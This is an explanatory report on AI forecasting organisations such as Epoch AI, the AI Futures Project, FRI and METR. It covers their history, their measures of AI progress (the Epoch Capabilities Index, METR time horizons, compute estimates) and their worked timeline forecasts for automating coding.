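# AI forecasting organisations: what they ask, how they choose their questions, and what their answers are worth

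## What is an AI forecasting organisation, and which ones are there?

An AI forecasting organisation mainly produces public, checkable statements about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), or the data behind them. About eight groups fit this description. Most are small nonprofits, and the oldest dates from 2014. Three of the best known are Epoch AI, which collects data on what goes into AI systems and how well they perform; the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of the coming years; and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and skilled forecasters.

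The most important word in that definition is "checkable". *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024) quotes two predictions that are hard to check. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, expected AI that can do any human task in the "reasonably close-ish future". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought human-level AI was "going to take a long time". Neither man gave a year or a test of what would count, so it is hard to imagine an event that would prove either of them wrong. A forecasting organisation tries to supply the year, the test and a probability.

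The definition also requires forecasts to be an organisation's main product, which excludes AI companies and grant-makers. AI companies make forecasts but earn their money by selling models, and grant-makers forecast mostly to decide what to fund. METR, a nonprofit that mainly tests AI models, is a borderline case. This report includes it because other groups base so many forecasts on its measurements that the rest would be hard to follow without it.

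### The basic terms

*Timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Henshall reported that one Epoch AI model gave an even chance of AI as consequential as the industrial revolution arriving by 2033. *Takeoff* is the period between AI that can automate AI research or coding and AI far beyond human ability, and the speed of progress during that period. In AI 2027, the scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, takeoff lasts about a year. *Impacts* are AI's effects on the economy, daily life and human safety. For example, GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, can produce explosive growth, and Epoch AI (2026) puts the share of yearly output that flows back into AI at over a fifth.

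Careful forecasters usually answer a timelines question with a *probability distribution*, which spreads probability over all the years in which the event might happen. It is usually summarised by its *median*, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, assuming science continued undisrupted. The combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The median is therefore 2047, but reporting only the median leaves out the 10% chance that it happens at least twenty years earlier.

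The median also differs from the *mode*, the single most likely year, and the difference has caused confusion. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write AI 2027, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median to 2028 while the team worked, though 2027 was still his modal year. A distribution could peak in 2027 and still have more than half its weight in later years, because in early 2025 only a couple of years lay before 2027 and many lay after it. Other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, though a title with a year in it tends to give people a different impression.

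*Operationalisation* means turning a vague question into one with a date and a rule that settles the answer. "When will AI be able to do a programmer's job?" is vague. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) instead asks when an AI model will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The answer is settled by METR's measurements of a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Operationalising a question makes it possible to show that a forecast was wrong, but some of the original meaning is lost. Here, a test made of separate tasks captures only part of a programmer's job, which also includes meetings, unclear requests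 and ten-year-old code that nobody understands.

Collecting probabilities from people through a structured survey, interview or tournament, as in the FRI question just described, is called *elicitation*. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Eli Lifland, a research lead at the AI Futures Project, is one. He ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of the forecasting initiative at RAND, an American think tank.

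Superforecasters stand out less in 2026 because AI systems now forecast about as well as they do. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The humans won by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers should find out how fast this skill declines on other kinds, such as "if this happens, how likely is that?" Human superforecasters also earn their records on a narrow range of questions, mostly ones that settle fairly soon, and it isn't obvious how much of their skill carries over to a question about 2040.

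### Where the groups came from

The philosopher and economist Katja Grace and the AI researcher Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014 to answer questions about the future of AI that matter for present decisions. It is best known for surveying AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions, to track how the answers change. Metaculus, where anyone can enter a probability on a public question, launched in 2016, according to Metaculus' *Predictions as Public Works Project*.

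Surveys record what people believe but don't show how well supported those beliefs are. Between about 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, tried to build estimates from first principles. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report used the computing power of brains to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, then estimated when someone could afford that much. Tom Davidson's report on "semi-informative priors" left out nearly all such detail and based its estimates on how often ambitious research goals succeed in a given year. Davidson later modelled takeoff, starting from computing power as Cotra had. These reports gave the younger groups specific claims to argue with. Two of Epoch AI's earliest publications were long explainers in which Anson Ho, one of its founders, analysed the biological-anchors and semi-informative-priors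 models in detail.

### Epoch AI: data and measurement

During the pandemic lockdown in 2020, Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish doctoral student at the University of Aberdeen, noticed that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. According to Henshall, Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos, who had heard him give a talk at their old high school, spent their spare time going through hundreds of papers and recording how much computing power and data each significant model had used. Sevilla then paused his doctorate and called for volunteers. The group published its findings in early 2022, and they were well received. At a retreat that April, the members decided to become an organisation.

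Because of that history, accounts differ on when Epoch was founded. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* dates the founding to the volunteer project of 2021, while others date it to April 2022. Epoch became a legally independent nonprofit in early 2025. The seven founders were Sevilla, Villalobos, Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Marius Hobbhahn and Edu Roldán. The staff had grown to 13 by mid-2024 and to 21 full-time by January 2026.

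Epoch AI launched in 2022 to clarify "when and how" transformative AI would arrive, but today it is perhaps better described as a statistics office that also forecasts. Its stated aim is now to improve society's understanding of the drivers, progress and impact of AI, from a neutral standpoint. In 2025 it published 38 short data analyses, 40 newsletter issues and four new interactive databases, compared with 14 reports and papers, which was 30% fewer than the year before. It also tracks the construction of data centres through satellite images and permits, and runs its own tests of new models. Its forecasts usually extrapolate from trends in such data. *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends the trends in computing power, electricity and training data to 2030, looks for obstacles that might stop them, and concludes that developers could probably overcome each one.

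### The AI Futures Project: models and scenarios

Kokotajlo came into the field through a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In this year-by-year story of how AI would develop, he anticipated chatbots made by further training of language models, models costing over $100 million, and systems that reason in steps. About a year later OpenAI hired him. He had promised a sequel covering 2027 and after, but, as Alexander recounts in *Introducing AI 2027*, he could not speculate freely in public while he worked there, and he did not publish it. He broke with the company in mid-2024, called for more openness from the leading AI companies, and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Jonas Vollmer formed the early team with him.

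As of December 2026, the AI Futures Project lists seven people, five of whom work mainly on research. In a 2025 appeal to donors, it called its work "full-stack" futurism, meaning that it forecasts the whole course of events, including how governments react and whether the AI does what its makers intend, while others might project only computing power or test scores. It draws on trend extrapolation, detailed spreadsheets, conversations with experts, industry rumours, and a four-hour tabletop exercise in which eight to fourteen players take roles such as the US president or the head of the leading AI company. It also maintains a mathematical model of AI timelines and takeoff. The group recommends policy too, and its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out what the team thinks the United States should do.

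Writing a scenario forces an author to make the parts fit together, which reveals gaps that a probability alone would not. But every added detail makes the complete scenario less likely to come true. A reader can fairly treat the scenario as a worked example and the probability distribution behind it as the actual forecast.

### The Forecasting Research Institute: panels and tournaments

FRI comes from a different tradition, the psychology of judgement. Its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, ran the research that made superforecasters famous. Open Philanthropy dates its support for his planning work to October 2021 in *Forecasting Research Institute*. FRI announced itself in December 2022 with a core team of six: Tetlock, Michael Page, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Tegan McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs. Its *About FRI* gives the mission as advancing the science of forecasting to improve decisions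 on high-stakes issues. These issues include AI, nuclear war and biological weapons.

Early forecasting research used questions chosen to give clean evidence about forecasting itself. According to the launch announcement of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), this left out very unlikely events, outcomes decades away, and subjects too complex for one question. Distant outcomes are hard to score because nobody can reward forecasters today for being right about 2100. FRI set out to explore *reciprocal scoring* as one remedy. This method rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will answer, in the hope that the best way to do so is to think honestly and carefully. It can only be a substitute for checking forecasts against what happens, since both groups may make the same mistake.

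By then the team had already run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which over 200 domain experts and skilled forecasters debated threats to humanity over the next century. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now studies AI mainly through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. It has also begun to use AI models instead of people for some forecasts. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard from September 2026, publishes weekly probabilities of catastrophe from a set of leading AI models, each of which does its own research on the web.

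### The other groups

AI Impacts still exists but is barely active. In October 2023 it listed four full-time staff, all of whom now appear among its past contributors. In late November 2026 it listed Grace as its only researcher, with two people in support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in Berkeley, hosts the project. At the start of 2026, the newest post on the AI Impacts blog was an October 2025 explanation of how the survey works. People still cite the 2023 results widely, although forecasts in the field have changed a good deal since then.

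Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter, and its current Metaculus Cup runs from August 2026 to January 2027. AI Digest makes interactive explainers about AI and runs a yearly forecasting survey. The 2026 edition, made with the AI Futures Project, asks about test scores, company revenues, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Forethought, where Davidson now works, is a small research group that relies mainly on argument and economic theory. Its main subject is what happens once AI can do AI research. METR studies how much AI helps the people who build it, in addition to its work on time horizons.

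| Group | Main question | Method | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | What drives AI progress, and can it continue? | Data collection, model testing, extrapolation | Databases, charts, short analyses |
| AI Futures Project | How might AI pass human ability, step by step? | Mathematical models, scenarios, tabletop exercises | Long scenarios, timeline updates |
| Forecasting Research Institute | What do experts and superforecasters expect, and why do they differ? | Repeated panels, tournaments | Median forecasts by group |
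| AI Impacts | What do AI researchers expect? | Large occasional surveys | Survey papers |
| Metaculus | What does a crowd of forecasters think? | Open platform, tournaments | Continuously updated probabilities |
| AI Digest | What will the coming year bring? | Yearly public survey | Forecasts compared with outcomes |
| Forethought | What happens once AI does AI research? | Theory, economic models | Essays and papers |
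| METR | What can AI do now? | Tests on tasks of known length | Time horizons |

The groups are more closely connected than they appear in the table. Kokotajlo and FRI's McCaslin both worked at AI Impacts. Besiroglu led strategy at Metaculus before Epoch, Lifland co-founded the organisation behind AI Digest, and in January 2026 Cotra and Davidson both sat on the board of Epoch AI. The groups also use each other's measurements. The AI Futures Project took its estimate of recent software progress from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's combined score for AI models, while FRI asks its panel about METR's time horizons, and METR has paid for a benchmark that Epoch is building. When several of these groups arrive at similar dates, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups, because an error in one widely used measurement could affect all their forecasts.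 Their views still differ, even within a single group. In 2024, Henshall found that colleagues at Epoch working from the same data placed transformative AI anywhere from a decade to a century away.

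## How fast is AI improving now, and what is driving it?

AI forecasters spend much of their effort studying the present because their most common method is extrapolation, which requires measuring a trend before extending it. Small errors in the measured trend also grow over time. If a quantity triples every year but a forecaster believes it doubles, the forecast will be too low by a factor of more than seven after five years.

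AI progress is hard to measure because AI companies hold most of the data, including each model's computing power, cost and internal test results. They publish less of this than they once did. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how much computation it took to train. Outsiders therefore rely on evidence that companies can't easily hide, such as buildings and chip purchases, and on tests that anyone can run once a model is on sale.

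### Computing power, chips and money

Epoch AI's oldest project is a record of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is easy to estimate when a company publishes the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³, operations.

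When a company discloses nothing, estimators have to work out its training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the company manages to use, and the length of the training run. Suppose news reports point to 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of full speed. The total is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. All four numbers are partly guesses, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, which makes it a poor basis for ranking two rival models. Errors of that size matter less for the long-run trend, in which compute has grown several-fold every year, unless they are all in the same direction.

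Data centres are too big to hide, so outsiders can estimate their computing capacity from satellite images. The images show the cooling equipment on and around the buildings. Since nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, the amount of cooling indicates how much power a site can draw. Dividing that by the power each chip needs gives a rough number of chips. Building and electricity permits provide a check, and sometimes reveal a company's plans before construction starts. These estimates allow comparisons that no company would publish. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

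Chip sales are another measure of how fast AI computing power is growing. Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before. Epoch AI found that the computing power in those shipments had doubled, because the newer chips were more powerful. Worldwide, the computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate it doubles every nine months, though this is well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10% in China.

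AI companies are also spending much more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

### One scale for many tests: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Chips and money are inputs to AI development. To measure what the resulting models can do, researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to *saturate* within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to full marks and the test can no longer distinguish between them. On a new, very hard benchmark, every model scores near zero, so it can't distinguish between them either. Each benchmark is informative only for the few years in between, which is too short to show a long-run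 trend.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine benchmarks that each measure only a short stretch of progress. Suppose one model has taken only an easy test and scored 90%, and another has taken only a hard test and scored 40%. Their scores can't be compared directly. But if a third model has taken both tests, its two scores show how much harder the second test is, and that links the other two models. With well over a hundred models and many overlapping tests, there are enough links to place all the models and tests on one scale. Epoch AI maintains an up-to-date version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

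The statistics come from school exams, where the same problem arises when pupils sit different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Together they give the score that a model should get:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope controls how quickly the score changes around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A benchmark with a steep slope separates similar models sharply but saturates quickly as models improve.

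A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain all the scores. It uses no information about when a model came out or how much compute went into it, so a steady rise over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption by Epoch AI. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

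Until November 2026, the fit produced a single best value for each model, and Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on resampled data. The revised index is Bayesian and produces a probability distribution for every unknown. A model's published score is the mean of its distribution, with a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model of test scores is right. Bogaart and colleagues use the distributions to compare models directly, giving GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average, so the revision mainly changed how much confidence to place in a ranking.

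The new Bayesian method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI records it as 99.9%, which is an arbitrary cut-off. Within a fortnight, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index depends on this choice. If so, the newest models are probably the most affected, because they get the most perfect scores.

On 11 November 2026 the highest score on Epoch AI's index was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, with GPT-6 Astra next at 169. Within a week GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Fable 5.2 in the top two. Differences of a few points need some care, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive and a model's score can change even when nobody has retested it. Before the index was revised, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166. An overall score can also hide differences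 between subjects. Lee gave Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

The index also inherits the faults of its underlying tests. Companies may publish only flattering results, so Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. Companies may also train their models to score well on particular benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the gap between those models and the best closed ones could be wider than the index shows.

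### Human working time: METR's time horizon

An ECI of 174 means nothing without other scores to compare it with. METR's time horizon is easier to grasp because it is measured in human working time, so forecasters often use it to estimate when AI will reach milestones.

To measure a model's time horizon, METR first times people doing the tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the average time of those who succeed (a geometric mean, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average). An AI agent then tries each of the hundred-odd tasks six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the tasks take humans longer. The model's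 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. The AI is typically several times faster than a person on tasks that it completes. It also doesn't have an even chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

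Recent horizons are much longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures as about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. That was still its highest published figure in August.

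METR needs failures as well as successes to position the curve accurately, and when it expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, there were already relatively few that the latest models failed (METR, 2026). If a model fails only a handful of tasks, one or two broken or unusual ones can determine whether the curve crosses 50% at 20 hours or at 60. Longer tasks would help, but to time a month-long task, METR would have to pay several skilled people for a month each and hope that some of them finish. For some tasks, it already relies on experts' guesses instead of timed attempts.

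This is a problem for forecasts tied to the measure, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's question about 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more. A model that passes that test will probably have a 50% horizon well above 16 hours, where METR can't measure it reliably with its present tasks. A 99% horizon would be more useful to an employer than the current 50% and 80% horizons, but measuring it would take many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

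### Is progress speeding up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon (on a logarithmic scale, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line), a combined index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming.

A flexible enough curve will fit almost any set of past data, so a good fit alone proves little. Epoch AI therefore fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to only the results before a cut-off, and checked how well each one predicted the next six months. It then moved the cut-off forward by one result and repeated the test.

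On three of the four measures, the evidence of acceleration was strong. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Epoch AI later updated the comparison with data up to September 2026 and found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 ECI points a year since the first appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning. The top models also now hold first place for less time. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted in July that no model since had led for as long.

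WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have recently trained for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study could have missed a change of pace. The three measures that showed a speed-up test programming and mathematics heavily, where a computer can check the answer and companies have focused much of their training. The study has no data on legal advice or management, for example, so it would be a mistake to assume the same speed-up there.

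The most important question for a forecaster may be whether AI progress is still speeding up, and Epoch AI could not answer it. Several curves that keep bending upwards predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines, and two years of data are not enough to tell which is right. If the straight lines are right, AI moved once to a faster but steady pace, and at 14 points a year the best score would reach about 184 at the start of 2028. The score could be far higher by then if the pace is still rising, as the curves imply.

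Fable 5.2's score is weak evidence that progress is speeding up. Extending the straight line to mid-November 2026 gives a score of about 168, with a 90% range for the next record-holder of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range. But the line is based on scores from before the Bayesian revision, so part of the gap may only reflect the shift in the scale. One model in twenty should also score above such a range by chance. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI systems are now speeding up AI research, but treat the score as a single data point.

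The cause of the earlier acceleration is not settled either. Within a few months, companies released the first reasoning models, began using much more computing power while a model answers, and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever worked. Because these changes came so close together, the trend data can't separate their effects. The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed the ECI's acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

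A sudden increase in the supply of chips is a less likely explanation. The growth of new computing capacity slowed after 2023, just as progress on the tests sped up. Companies buy chips well before they release the models trained on them, so chips bought in 2023 contributed to some of the later progress. Still, the timing suggests that how companies used their computing power mattered at least as much as how quickly they bought more. Hardware has also become better suited to running finished models, which depends on memory and connections between chips as well as raw speed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

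### Can the growth in computing power last until 2030?

If computing power does drive much of the progress, a forecast for 2030 depends on whether computing power can keep growing. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* examines the main reasons it might not. Making models larger might stop improving them. Companies might run out of human-written text, electricity or investors' money. They might also choose to stop scaling up, because better algorithms made huge training runs unnecessary or because they could earn more by using their chips to serve customers.

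If growth continues as the report expects, the largest AI projects in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and draw gigawatts of electricity, as much as a large city. Text written by AI models could make up for a shortage of human text. Gas turbines, or solar panels with batteries, could supply power faster than new grid connections, and a company could spread one training run over several sites. Investors would keep paying as long as revenues kept growing at roughly their recent rate.

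The 2026 spending figures make that last condition look the hardest to meet. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was equivalent to almost $40 billion a year. If it quadrupled in each of the next two years, that one company would be spending more than $600 billion a year by late 2028. Unless revenue also grows enormously, the trend will slow before 2030, so a forecaster who extends the compute trend to the end of the decade is also forecasting AI companies' sales. Progress could continue even if spending slowed, because much of it seems to have come from better training methods.

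### Clean tasks are not whole jobs

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether six models could replace its staff by giving them 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the answer was "not yet". By the next month two stronger models were available, the highest-scoring on Epoch AI's own index. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither they nor the four other models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A few tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, but they show that a model can achieve a record score and still fail to do an analyst's job.

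This is partly because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and results that a computer can check, which most jobs lack. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. The human times also come from people new to the task. Someone who already knows the project might finish in a fraction of the time, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee.

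Nearly all of METR's tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found that time horizons are also growing exponentially in other fields, but from very different levels. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model that can handle two days of self-contained programming might manage only a few minutes of some other job.

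## When will AI reach human-level ability?

In August 2026, the three forecasters who run the AI Futures Project's model gave median dates between late 2027 and early 2030 for the full automation of programming at a leading AI company. A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as skilled people across most cognitive work. The median expert answered 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. The dates differ partly because the two groups asked about different things and partly because they disagree. Separating these causes requires looking at how each group gets its date.

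### Extending a trend: the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its current model in December 2025. The model's first major milestone is the *Automated Coder* (AC), an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is much narrower than human-level ability, for which the project uses *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its charts, the project uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI.

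The model measures progress in *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for better software. A developer that learns to train an equally good model with half the computation has doubled its effective compute. To predict when an Automated Coder will arrive, the forecasters estimate how fast effective compute is growing and how much of it an Automated Coder would need. The amount needed is harder to estimate because nobody has built an Automated Coder. The forecasters therefore look for an *anchor*, something that they can measure today, that rises with effective compute, and whose value at the milestone they can guess.

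Their original anchor was METR's time horizon. In April 2026 the longest 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours. Kokotajlo, the project's director, guessed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year of work, or roughly 2,000 hours, which is a little over ten doublings away. He thought the horizon was doubling every four months. At that pace it would reach one year of work in about three and a half years, in the autumn of 2029. Yet his median in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was mid-2028. The full model can produce earlier dates than this simplified calculation because it lets later doublings come faster.

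Forecasters disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up in this way, and the answer can move the date by years. The one-year requirement is also a guess. Kokotajlo's estimate was three years until Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. METR's tasks are self-contained, and even year-long tasks of that kind would be only part of an engineer's job.

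Measurements of time horizon have become noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. That twelvefold range is more than three and a half doublings, so at four months per doubling, forecasters are unsure by more than a year about where the trend stands today. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) suggests that time horizon may be too poorly defined for this purpose, and that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work could reduce the uncertainty.

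### A calculation with coding uplift

In August the AI Futures Project added two more anchors, coding uplift and company revenue. *Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 2x means that they get through their coding in half the time, and 1x means that AI is no help at all. The forecasters therefore subtract one, which leaves only the gain, and assume that the gain doubles at a steady rate. Three numbers then give a date:

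months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x now, 20x at the Automated Coder, and five months per doubling. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Different inputs give quite different dates:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
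|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.4x | 5 months | 5.6 | 28 | December 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

The last two rows use the extremes of the evidence that Kokotajlo considered. An experiment by METR found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an internal survey. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole, and the uplift for coding alone would presumably be higher. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement between the extremes.

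The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo settled on five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. The team argues that consistent exaggeration would not affect the growth rate much. That seems fair, but the two surveys also used different methods. The earlier figure is a median from staff chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean. The starting gain is also so small that a modest error matters. If the true uplift in the earlier survey was 1.5x, the uncorrected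 doubling time rises from two months to 2.7.

By contrast, the forecast depends little on how much uplift is required. The full model gives 32x in the median case, and the team lowered this to 20x because a company could also use AI for coding less efficiently than people. Using 32x instead would push the forecast back by less than four months. This is the main reason the forecasters now give uplift the most weight. They also think uplift grows more like a steady exponential than time horizon does. The main advantage of time horizon is that METR can actually measure it.

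A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post raised a more basic objection, that making engineers faster does not make them unnecessary. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly but could not do the remaining 5%, engineers would be twenty times as fast, but a company that fired them could not finish its software. The full model accounts for this by representing the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve that eventually passes 100%. The team thinks it unrealistic that people would keep an advantage at some important coding task forever. This assumption is plausible, but the uplift data collected so far cannot test it.

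The revenue anchor works in a similar way. So far, the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess what a company's annualised revenue would be when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers. Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year, but the forecasters assume a current rate of five to seven times a year because they expect growth to slow soon.

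All three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence, though how much more is debatable. The team admits it may have leaned towards familiar answers when choosing the inputs, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his. All three versions also share one forecast of how fast effective compute will grow, so an error in that forecast would move all the dates together.

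### How the dates have moved

The project's dates have not always moved in the same direction. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the models behind AI 2027 had, largely because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. During 2026 the dates came closer again. These are the team's medians for the Automated Coder:

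| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | – | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

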